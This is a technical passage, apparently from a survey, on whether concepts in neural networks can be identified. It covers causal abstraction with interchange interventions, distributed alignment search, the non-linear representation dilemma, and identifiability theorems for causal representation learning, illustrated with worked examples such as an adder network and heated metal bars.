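The numbers 4, 5 and 6 are each three more than 1, 2 and 3, so replacing any two of the inputs adds six. The first swap can't distinguish x + y from y + z, but the second can. Geiger, Lu and colleagues require the match to hold for every pair of inputs. In practice few networks match perfectly, and researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts. A score of 100 per cent on a sample of swaps means only that the sample contained no counterexample. In a task with two equally common answers, a group of neurons that does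 nothing can still score about 50 per cent, because about half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

Unlike probes, interchange interventions detect only information that affects the output. Suppose L₁ also contains a copy of z that the later layers don't use. A probe would find z there, but the swap would still give 12, because the copied 6 has no effect on the output. L₁ therefore passes the causal abstraction test even though it contains more than S. It would fail the PIDA test from the causal account, because its activity changes with z even when x and y stay fixed.

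Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A tree of logical steps had generated the dataset's correct answers, and the team drew its simple models from this tree. A network based on BERT, an early language model, reached 88 per cent accuracy, and its internal activity partly followed the steps of the tree. An older type of network reached 46 per cent, and the team found no such structure in it.

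*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a later general account of the theory, also allows swaps in which the inserted activity comes from a run that an earlier swap has changed. This lets researchers test several steps of an algorithm together.

### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

The adder example assumed that S has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this assumption can produce a false negative. Their example is a tiny network that receives two truth values p and q, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two internal neurons:

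$$H_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Suppose H₁ stands for p. When p is false and q is true, (H₁, H₂) is (−0.34, 0.94). When both are true, it is (0.60, 1.28). Copying H₁ from the second case into the first gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The simple model predicts "true", because p and q should now both be true, so the guess that H₁ stands for p fails.

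The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, and 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle. If we rotate the axes back, the two new coordinates equal p and q exactly. The two cases are then (0, 1) and (1, 1), and copying the first coordinate from the second case into the first gives (1, 1). Rotating this back to the neurons gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network represents p along a direction that combines both neurons.

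Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. A researcher chooses the simple model, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. For many pairs of inputs, the search rotates the layer's activity for both, replaces the chosen coordinates of one with those of the other, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference between the output and the simple model's prediction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, later made the search learn the number of dimensions as well, and they applied this version to the language model Alpaca.

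Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the statements "the first object equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" have the same truth value. The search found a rotation with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy for a simple model that computes the two equalities and then compares them.

They also reached 100 per cent on a language task with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the activity they had found could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, from which later layers could work out the entailment. This matches the last row of the table above, where L₁ contains x and y separately and passes every test for x + y. In the equality network, by contrast, nobody could split the representation of "first equals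 second" into representations of the two objects. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed that variable. Checking this requires looking for smaller variables in the same place. By the vocabulary-based standard of the previous section, the entailment variable would leak, since it carries information about the words beyond whether one entails the other.

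Using a rotation also assumes that the concepts' reading vectors are perpendicular. Rotations preserve right angles, so they cannot otherwise give two concepts separate coordinates. In the earlier example with reading vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), no rotation can separate the concepts, but a more general linear map can. *Finding Alignments* defines the swap for any invertible function, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in the same general way, with an extra set of coordinates for activity that has no effect on behaviour. Allowing any invertible function captures concepts that a rotation would miss, but it also creates the most serious problem for the account.

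### When the map does the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their notion of abstraction is the one researchers use in practice, where every inserted value comes from running the network on some input. The theorem has five conditions, which in informal terms are:

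- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and for digital images.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activity.
- At every layer, for any possible output, some activity would make the rest of the network produce it.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. Sutter and colleagues show, for example, that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

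The adder shows roughly how such a translation can make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't use. Every input produces different activity at a layer, so a complicated enough map can compute x, y and z from that activity, then put x + y in one block of coordinates and everything else in another. After a swap, the two blocks usually form a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate that combination back into any activity not already in use, including one that makes the later layers output the right sum. The network never adds x and y separately from z, because the map does that addition. Another map could do the same for an algorithm that adds y and z first.

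The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and finding it could be impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from one that left the neurons as they were, to linear maps, to invertible neural networks. On the task with two equalities, linear maps did worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, as in the original experiments. This would normally suggest that the equalities are no longer available there as separate variables. But the non-linear maps reached close to perfect accuracy at every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

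They also tested four language models from the Pythia family on texts that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the language model should name Juana as the recipient. The simple model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest language models had learned the task, but they found non-linear maps that aligned all four with the simple model. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect.

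The random models and the theorem support different criticisms. Swapping an input's activity with itself changes nothing under any map, so a random network still gives wrong answers to ordinary inputs. The formal definition requires the network and the algorithm to agree on those inputs too, so it excludes networks that can't do the task. The Pythia results show that interchange intervention accuracy can be perfect even when a network fails this requirement, so reports of it should always include the network's ordinary accuracy. The theorem is more damaging because it applies to networks that solve the task and meet the full definition.

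### Limiting the map

Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This rise would be expected if the linear map were detecting something the model had learned. But the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

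Restricting the search to linear maps also makes causal abstraction depend on the geometric account's assumption that concepts are linear. If a concept isn't linear, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher can't tell from the low score whether the network lacks the variable or stores it nonlinearly. The third layer of the equality network is an example. Using a successful linear search as evidence that all concepts are linear would also be circular, since the search considered only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing maps of several kinds, but admit they have no formal justification for preferring the linear result, even where it seems more natural.

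A second reply is that a real explanation should hold for new inputs. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the learned map had low accuracy on texts with names that were not in its training data. A map that has memorised how to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" is little evidence of how the model handles names in general. This test is useful, but a researcher has to decide which inputs count as new. In the main experiments, the maps did work on texts outside the training set, including maps for untrained networks.

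One could also accept more complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers working on probes had faced the same choice, because a complex enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed several ways of measuring how much a probe could memorise, or how long a description it needed, but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

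Even with a limited map, one network may have several explanations. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this style of research "what-then-where", because a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables. According to Sutter and colleagues, that paper shows that many algorithms can align with the same network. The algorithm is therefore not identifiable, in the first section's sense. A researcher who tries "add x and y first" and gets a high score may stop there and never learn that "add y and z first" would have scored as well.

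The consistency condition doesn't require the map to be understandable to a person, and none of these limits makes it so. A rotation of a layer with 4,096 dimensions is a table of almost 17 million numbers, and nobody can look at it and see why it picks out S. The researcher names the variable before the search begins, and the condition concerns only what the variable does, so renaming S "the product" wouldn't change any score.

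### Concepts that lose information

Several recent papers change the definition. One difficulty is that a simple model has to treat different detailed states as the same. In the adder, activity from (4, 5, 6) and activity from (3, 6, 1) both stand for S = 9, so they must have the same effect when inserted at L₁. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share one value in the simple model only if they have the same later effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition. The paper argues that most methods for compressing data probably do too, since some of the information they discard is likely to matter.

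The main example has three insurance plans. Two are cheap, and insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under the first but 10 per cent under the second. The third is expensive, and insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under it. A data scientist merges the first two plans into "cheap". The effect of giving somebody a cheap plan is then ambiguous, because the approval rate could be 90 or 10 per cent. Under the older definitions, no simple model with the variable "cheap" is an abstraction of the detailed one.

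Xia and Bareinboim's remedy, projected abstraction, treats "cheap" as a random choice between the plans it covers, so the result depends on the mix of plans. In their example, four out of five cheap plans at one company are the good one, compared with one out of five at a second company. If each company keeps its usual mix, "cheap" means an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the simple model, the company still makes a difference after the plan type is fixed, because it indicates which cheap plan is more likely.

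A network that sorts fruit might respond differently to crimson and to orange-red, while the simple model has only "red". Under the older definition, "red" is then not a variable in the network's computation. The newer definition, which is closer to how people use colour words, allows it to be one, but treats its effect as an average over the shades in some collection of pictures. Two researchers using different collections could therefore correctly measure different effects for the same concept in the same network.

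*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) addresses this dependence on the data more directly. The definition by Rubenstein and colleagues requires consistency under one fixed distribution of the noise terms, while a stronger version by Beckers and Halpern requires it under every distribution. Felekis and colleagues take an intermediate approach, learning a linear map that keeps the worst-case gap between the two routes small across all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. Their work relates pairs of causal models, not networks and algorithms, but the same precaution might help with networks too, since the Pythia map failed on unfamiliar names.

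Other revisions change which parts of the two models have to match. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) drops the requirement that one detailed model account for every variable of the simple one. In its example, one detailed model includes hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another includes wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Each covers only part of a simple model of the forest, but together they cover all of it. An explanation of a network could likewise have some variables in the network and others in a program that the network uses.

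Lorenz and Tull tighten the definition instead. They use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to describe both models as diagrams of connected parts. Constructive abstraction compares the overall behavior of the two models after an intervention. Their mechanism-level abstraction also requires each equation of the simple model to match a definite arrangement of parts in the detailed one. For the adder, some part of the network would have to compute S from x and y, and some part would have to compute the output from S and z, each in agreement with its own equation. They prove which ways of dividing up the detailed model make this possible, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter standard. The standard also doesn't by itself limit how complicated the translation may be, so it doesn't obviously answer the objection from unrestricted maps.

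## Which concepts can be recovered from data

In causal abstraction, researchers can overwrite any number inside the network. Somebody with only a folder of photographs can't do that to the process that produced them, and has to infer the hidden variables from the pictures. One folder is not enough without further assumptions, because scrambled versions of the variables fit it equally well. Most theorems in this area therefore start from several datasets collected under different conditions, called environments, but with the same mixing function, which turns the hidden variables into data. Each theorem specifies what may change between environments and shows that only one set of hidden variables fits all the datasets, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

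### The trace of one changed mechanism

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, prove one of the simplest of these theorems. In their setting, the hidden causal model and the mixing function are both linear. A made-up example with two variables follows the logic of their proof. The temperature T of some metal bars affects their redness R, with both measured as departures from the average:

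$$T \leftarrow N_1, \qquad R \leftarrow T + N_2$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The learner's only data are two sensor readings, X₁ = R + T and X₂ = R − T.

The proof compares probability densities. For Gaussian variables, the logarithm of the density times −2 is a constant plus a sum of squares, one for each equation in the causal model. Leaving out the constant, this sum is

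$$D_0 = T^2 + (R - T)^2$$

The first square comes from the equation for temperature and the second from the equation for redness. Now suppose that a thermostat reduces the variance of the temperature to ¼. This changes the first square to 4T² and leaves the second alone, so the difference between the new sum and the old one is

$$D_T - D_0 = \big[4T^2 + (R-T)^2\big] - \big[T^2 + (R-T)^2\big] = 3T^2$$

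The redness of the bars also varies less than before, because temperature affects it. But the equation for redness has not changed, so its square cancels, and the difference depends only on temperature.

The learner can calculate this difference without knowing T. The inverse of the sensors' covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, contains the coefficients of the sum of squares in terms of X₁ and X₂. The precision matrices for the two datasets differ by

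$$\Theta_T - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} = 0.75 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix represents 0.75(X₁ − X₂)². Because this is a multiple of a single square, the learner can conclude that X₁ − X₂ is a hidden variable multiplied by an unknown constant. Here, X₁ − X₂ = 2T.

For a third dataset, somebody paints each bar at random, so that redness has variance ¼ and no longer depends on temperature. This replaces the equation for redness, and the difference becomes

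$$D_R - D_0 = 4R^2 - (R-T)^2$$

It contains the square of the new equation minus the square of the old one. This expression cannot be written as a single square, and Squires and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the changed variable has a cause. Here the only possible cause is temperature. Paint makes redness independent of temperature, so the learner can find redness by looking for a combination of the sensors that is uncorrelated with X₁ − X₂ in the painted data. The only such combination is X₁ + X₂, which equals 2R. The learner can then return to the unpainted bars and measure how strongly redness depends on temperature.

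With more variables, the proof goes through the graph from causes to effects. It starts with datasets whose difference is a single square, since the variables changed in them have no causes. The next step is to remove the directions already found from the other differences and look for a dataset with only one new direction left. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which variable each intervention changed.

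Leaving out an intervention can make it ambiguous which hidden variables produced the data. Without the painted bars, another model whose hidden variables are T and R − T, with no arrow between them, fits the two remaining datasets perfectly. Here R − T is the part of the redness that temperature doesn't explain. Squires and colleagues give a similar example and prove that, in the worst case, n hidden variables require n interventions.

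The kind of intervention also matters. Paint is a perfect intervention, meaning it cuts a variable off from all its causes. Suppose the workshop instead reduced the noise in the redness to ¼ and left the effect of temperature in place. The difference would be 3(R − T)², and the learner would again mistake R − T for a basic variable. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that if all the interventions change only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data. Interventions that alter the effects of a variable's causes without removing them are more useful, but the learner can recover only which variables are ancestors of which, not the variables themselves.

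### Other mixing functions and other changes

Photographs are not linear functions of temperature and redness, so the hidden variables can't be recovered from the precision matrix of the pixels. Buchholz and colleagues instead compare the log densities of two datasets at the same picture. As in the proof of the concept theorem, the camera's distortion cancels, and a classifier can estimate what remains, the same kind of quadratic expression in the hidden variables as for the metal bars. They prove that these expressions determine the mixing function up to a linear map, so the linear theorem applies to the problem that remains. Their theorem allows almost any mixing function but requires the hidden variables to follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. They also show that it fails with no restriction on the noise.

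*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) instead allows the hidden variables almost any distribution but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. Suppose the true and learned decoders are both polynomials of degree 2, with one hidden variable z and a learned version ẑ. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, which the true decoder never produces. So ẑ must be a linear function of z plus a constant. With several hidden variables, the same argument shows only that each learned variable is a linear combination of the true ones, plus a constant. To separate them, Ahuja and colleagues use datasets in which an intervention fixes one variable at a constant value, and they require one learned coordinate to be constant there too. If that coordinate contained any of the other variables, it would vary, so it can contain only the fixed one. Buchholz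 and colleagues have to exclude such interventions because their theorem doesn't hold for them.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen et al., 2023) drops both kinds of restriction. It assumes no particular form for the causal model or the mixing function, but in general it requires two different perfect interventions on each variable.

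The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), introduced in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), is an older approach that uses no interventions. It assumes that each observation comes with extra recorded information, such as a class label or the time. The hidden variables must be independent once this information is known, and their distributions must change with it. Let k be the number of quantities that describe how each variable's distribution changes, such as 2 for a Gaussian's mean and variance. Then n variables require nk + 1 sufficiently different values of the extra information. Even then, if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, the data can't rule out mixtures of them. Pictures from factories that differ only in average size and average redness would therefore not be enough, however many factories there were.

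The table compares these theorems with the concept theorem of Rajendran and colleagues. All of them assume that the mixing function is injective.

| Theorem | Hidden variables | Mixing function | Datasets needed | What the learner recovers | Causal graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Independent, given the extra information | Almost any | nk + 1 values of the extra information | All n variables, up to order and a separate stretching of each | No |
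| Ahuja and colleagues | Almost any distribution | Polynomial | Ordinary data, and one dataset per variable with that variable fixed | The fixed variables, up to order, shift and scale | Not from the theorem itself |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal model | Linear | Ordinary data, and one perfect intervention per variable | All n variables, up to order and scale | Yes |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear causal model with Gaussian noise | Any differentiable | Ordinary data, and one perfect intervention per variable | All n variables, up to order and scale | Yes |
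| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Almost any causal model | Almost any | Two perfect interventions per variable | All n variables, up to order and a separate stretching of each | Yes |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Almost any distribution | Any differentiable | Ordinary data, and typically n + 1 filtered datasets | Only the n chosen concepts, up to order, shift and scale | No |

In the last row, n is the number of concepts to be recovered, while in the other rows it is the number of hidden variables. If there are five hidden variables and the goal is to recover all of them, the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues requires six datasets and the concept theorem requires seven. The concept theorem requires fewer datasets only when there are at least two more hidden variables than concepts to be recovered.

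Later work relaxes the conditions further. Injectivity normally rules out having more hidden variables than measurements, but *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the linear theorem to this case by using statistics beyond means and covariances. The extension recovers the model's parameters but not every variable's value for each observation, because different settings of the variables can give the same measurements when variables outnumber measurements. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (ICML 2025) proves that comparing classes of observations recovers hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming a particular type of concept or a parametric model of the data.

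### One method of proof, two kinds of concept

All five researchers behind the concept theorem also worked on the interventional theorem of Buchholz and colleagues, and the two proofs are closely related. Both compare log densities and end up with squares of hidden quantities. For the metal bars, we can write down the difference between the log densities of the ordinary and the altered data, leaving out constants. If b is the redness a collector is looking for and σ² is the variance of the collector's errors, then

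$$\text{filtering for redness: } \frac{(R-b)^2}{2\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{painting: } \frac{4R^2 - (R-T)^2}{2}$$

The second expression contains the old equation for redness, which the paint replaced. A filter replaces no equation, so its expression lacks this term. The term shows what causes redness, so without it the concept theorem doesn't recover the graph. Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that their approach "sacrifices causal semantics".

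Even a theorem about interventions may not require an intervention. The proof by Ahuja and colleagues requires only a dataset in which one hidden variable stays constant while the others vary. They note that one could get this by selecting ordinary photographs with the same background colour. One could equally select objects whose size and redness add up to the same number. The theorem would then recover size plus redness, because a polynomial in size and redness is also a polynomial in their sum and difference.

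The shared method of proof is therefore weak evidence that the two accounts mean the same thing by a concept. The mathematics recovers the quantities that the datasets isolate, but what those quantities represent depends on how the datasets were made. They are causal variables if an experimenter changed one mechanism at a time, whereas if someone sorted pictures by some criterion, they are whatever that person was judging. Both accounts do, however, need informative differences between datasets as evidence for choosing among models that fit any one dataset equally well.

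### Attaching names to recovered variables

None of these theorems shows which recovered variable is the one people call "redness". Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, add a step that matches variables to named concepts, which connects the causal account to the vocabulary-based one. They first use a causal method to recover variables from data without concept labels. People then label a small number of examples with the values of the concepts they care about, and an estimator uses these labels to match each concept to a variable.

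For each concept, the estimator predicts the labels from all the recovered variables at once. A penalty called the group lasso discourages it from using more variables than it needs. If the redness labels depend only on the second variable, that variable should get a large weight and the others should get weights near zero. The estimator then matches each concept to a different variable, choosing the matching with the largest total weight. It also learns a function, either a straight line or a more flexible curve, that turns each variable into its concept.

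Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for the version with a finite list of features, the number of labelled examples n is sufficient if

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2}{E^2}\left(p + \sqrt{8p\ln(d/\delta)} + 8\ln(d/\delta)\right)$$

Here d is the number of concepts, p is the number of features used to describe each curve, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong match. E is the required accuracy of the weights, which for correct matching is half the size of the true weight. The constant c depends on how correlated the recovered variables are.

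Suppose there are ten concepts, each a linear function of its variable. The noise has a standard deviation one tenth the size of the true weight, no two variables have a correlation above 1/28, and the allowed chance of error is 5 per cent. The formula then gives about 2,500 labelled examples. With 100 concepts, it gives about 3,500, because the number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm.

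Even in the straight-line case, the theorem requires every correlation between recovered variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The size and redness of the printed objects had a correlation of 0.8, far above this limit. Such a strict condition is awkward for a method intended to handle concepts that depend on one another. Since the theorem takes the examples as given, somebody could perhaps meet the condition by labeling examples in which the variables are nearly uncorrelated. In experiments, the estimator also worked with much higher correlations than the theorem allows and many fewer labels than it requires.

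Fokkema and colleagues tested it on variables that three existing causal methods had recovered. One dataset was artificial, with ten causal variables, and the other consisted of computer-generated images of objects that varied in properties such as position, rotation and lighting. The table gives results for the linear version, averaged over 50 runs. R² is the share of the variation in a concept that its matched variable explains.

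| Data and causal method | Wrong matches, 20 labels | Wrong matches, 100 labels | Wrong matches, 10,000 labels | R², 100 labels | R², 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Artificial, iVAE | 41% | 20% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.48 |

A hundred labels were enough to find nearly all the matches in three of the four cases. With 10,000 labels, the estimator matched every concept in the artificial data to the right iVAE variable, but those variables explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the concepts. For this dataset, the right variable was defined as the one selected by a matching based on correlations, so even a correctly matched variable need not represent its concept well.

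More flexible functions helped with the images. A neural network raised R² for CITRIS-VAE from 0.44 to 0.65, though Fokkema and colleagues report that it took about 100 times as much computing time. On the artificial data, it raised R² for iVAE only from 0.28 to 0.31, which suggests that the problem was in the recovered variables. A few labels can name a variable only if a causal method has already separated it.

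The guarantee also depends on an answer to the main question in dispute, because Fokkema and colleagues assume that human concepts are the true causal variables, apart from their order and scale. An extension lets a concept depend on a group of causal variables, so it could cover an observer who sees only the total of two pigments, but each variable still belongs to only one group. An estate agent who used both "kerb appeal" and "well-kept garden" would break this rule, because the state of the garden affects both. Where the assumption holds, the causal and vocabulary-based accounts pick out the same concepts, and the method finds the translation between them, but it doesn't establish that the assumption holds for a particular reader.

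### Do the guarantees reach trained networks?

Most trained networks didn't learn from a carefully chosen set of interventions, so the theorems above don't apply to them directly. A weaker kind of uniqueness does apply to an idealised language model. Let f(x) be the vector that represents the text so far and g(y) the vector for a possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two words

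$$\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then be equal for every text and every pair of words. Take as many words y as the vectors have dimensions, and stack the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then L f(x) = L′f′(x). If the words are varied enough for L to be invertible,

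$$f(x) = L^{-1}L'f'(x)$$

Results showing that two models' representations differ only by a linear map cover a large class of neural networks. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) cites Roeder et al. (2021) for these results and treats them as a possible first stage. A network would recover the variables up to a linear mixture, and a causal method for linear mixtures would then separate them.

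Uniqueness up to a linear map is useful for the geometric account, because a concept that is linear in one of the models is linear in the other. It is less useful for the causal account, because the plain and blended encoders of the first section also differ only by a linear map. The result relates the models only to each other, so if the process that produces text doesn't have the form of the equation above, two models could agree perfectly and still have no linear connection to the variables behind the text. Separately trained models also don't give exactly the same probabilities, and if L is nearly non-invertible, small differences in probability can accompany large differences in representation.

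Rajendran and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they steer a language model towards truthfulness. They assume that large-scale training has already recovered the mixing function up to a linear map, and argue that this is plausible because the training data are so diverse. They don't prove that such data meet the conditions of their theorem.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for individual concepts in a trained network without labels, hoping that each vector in the learned dictionary stands for one concept. Using few vectors per object doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the objects are red or blue, and cubes or balls, and a network represents each one as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A dictionary with the entries "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" needs two entries for every object. A dictionary with the entries "red cube", "red ball", "blue cube" and "blue ball"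 is the same size and reconstructs the objects equally well, but needs only one. A method that favours fewer active entries will therefore produce the second dictionary, in which colour has no entry of its own. With ten colours and ten shapes, listing the combinations would take 100 entries instead of 20, so the dictionary's size affects which concepts appear in it.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues make a related criticism in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, drawing on other recent work. They note that sparse autoencoders may be unable to recover many concepts uniquely, and that an autoencoder might split "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". People can understand these parts, but the split makes it harder to change the concept of Einstein and observe the effect.

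Their own method looks only for concepts that explain a particular behaviour. In their main example, a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income occupations its answer depends on gender. This gives four groups of biographies, which differ in how likely the model is to answer yes. The method learns a short list of numbers from the model's internal activity, subject to two assumptions:

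- The log probability of each behaviour is a linear function of the concepts, apart from a term that is the same for all behaviours.
- For every concept, there are two groups such that changing that concept alone can move some example from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept can't.

The first assumption determines the concepts up to a linear map and a shift, much as in the argument about next words. The second separates the concepts from one another. For example, changing the behaviour of one middle-income group to that of the other requires a change in gender but not in occupation. During training, the method therefore searches for pairs of examples from different groups that differ in only one of the learned numbers. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

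In tests on artificial data with two concepts and linear mixing, the values recovered by the new method had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. Both representations contained all the information about the concepts, so they differed in how well they separated it. With three concepts and more complicated mixing, the new method scored 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a method that combined autoencoding with predicting the behaviour. The gap was larger on a separate disentanglement score, at 0.89 to 0.54. Goyal and colleagues also studied when the language model Llama-3.1-8B refuses requests. Nobody knows the true concepts in that case, and they acknowledge they can't verify the assumption about single changes.

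These concepts combine elements of several accounts. They are variables in a simple causal model of the network, as in causal abstraction, but the method learns them, so a researcher doesn't have to propose them. They also depend on how a researcher groups the model's behaviour. If all middle-income biographies were put into one group, gender would no longer distinguish any two groups, and the method would have no basis for recovering it, even though the network would still represent gender and use it in its answers.

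### From a theorem to a working method

Even when a theorem guarantees identifiability, a real method has limited data and imperfect training. No actual training run can meet all four conditions that *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists for iVAE's guarantee: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder whose output distributions can match the true ones, unlimited data, and training that finds the best possible solution.

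Too little data can be a serious obstacle even for the linear theorem. Squires and colleagues applied their method to measurements of gene activity in 90,000 lung-cancer cells, which carried different mutations of one gene. Nobody knows the true hidden variables in these cells, so to test the method they fitted a model to the measurements, treated it as the truth and generated new data from it. The method recovered this model, but the test used between 1 million and 100 million samples. This supports the method in principle but doesn't show that 90,000 cells are enough.

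Buchholz and colleagues tested their method on drawings of coloured balls whose positions influenced one another. With ten balls, which have 20 hidden coordinates, the recovered coordinates had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. The recovered graph had about 11 errors, compared with about 37 for a graph with no arrows. Although the scenes were far simpler than most photographs, the method used a million images, with 25,000 for each of 20 interventions and 500,000 without an intervention.

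Training can fail even when the data are sufficient. When the interventions cut a variable off from its causes but didn't shift its average, Buchholz and colleagues' neural network often failed to find the best solution, although their theorem guarantees that the data identify the variables. In one such test with linear mixing, a linear version of the method succeeded where the neural network failed. Khemakhem and colleagues found a different problem with time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a classifier to tell which segment of a recording each observation came from. On data they constructed so that one measurement was enough to identify the segment, the classifier became very accurate without separating the hidden variables. Methods that learn by telling interventional or filtered data from ordinary data could fail in the same way when the datasets are easy to tell apart.

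Wrong assumptions are harder to notice, since a model may fit the data well and still recover the wrong variables. Some can be detected. In the linear theorem, an intervention on one variable can add at most two squares to the difference between datasets, so a more complicated difference would suggest that the intervention changed several mechanisms. Squires and colleagues propose a statistical test for this, which could be useful in biology, where they expect some drugs to affect more than one process in a cell. Other assumptions are about the form of the data. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, such as text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible for such data.

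Khemakhem and colleagues used iVAE and an older method, time-contrastive learning, to estimate from brain scans which regions in and around the hippocampus influence one another. The known anatomical connections provide a partial check on the results. Both methods produced graphs with some arrows between regions that have no direct connection. The two wrong arrows in iVAE's graph could represent indirect effects that pass through another region, but those from time-contrastive learning could not. This is modest evidence in favour of iVAE on real data. However, the scanner measures these regions directly, so estimating the arrows between them is easier than recovering hidden variables from pictures.

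## What happens when one concept causes another

Heating a metal bar makes it redder, but painting it red doesn't heat it. On the simplest causal definition, a set of factors is disentangled only if setting any one of them leaves the others unchanged. Temperature and redness fail this test because heating the bar changes its redness. Yet people can tell the two apart, and a blacksmith would want a model to have a separate number for each.

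The bars in the previous section follow the equations T ← N₁ and R ← T + N₂, with noise terms of variance 1. Forcing the temperature T to 2 raises the average redness R from 0 to 2, but forcing the redness to 2 leaves the average temperature at 0. An effect in one direction is enough to make the pair entangled. The size and redness of the printed objects passed the same test despite a correlation of 0.8, because the correlation came from a common cause.

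### Separate numbers for dependent factors

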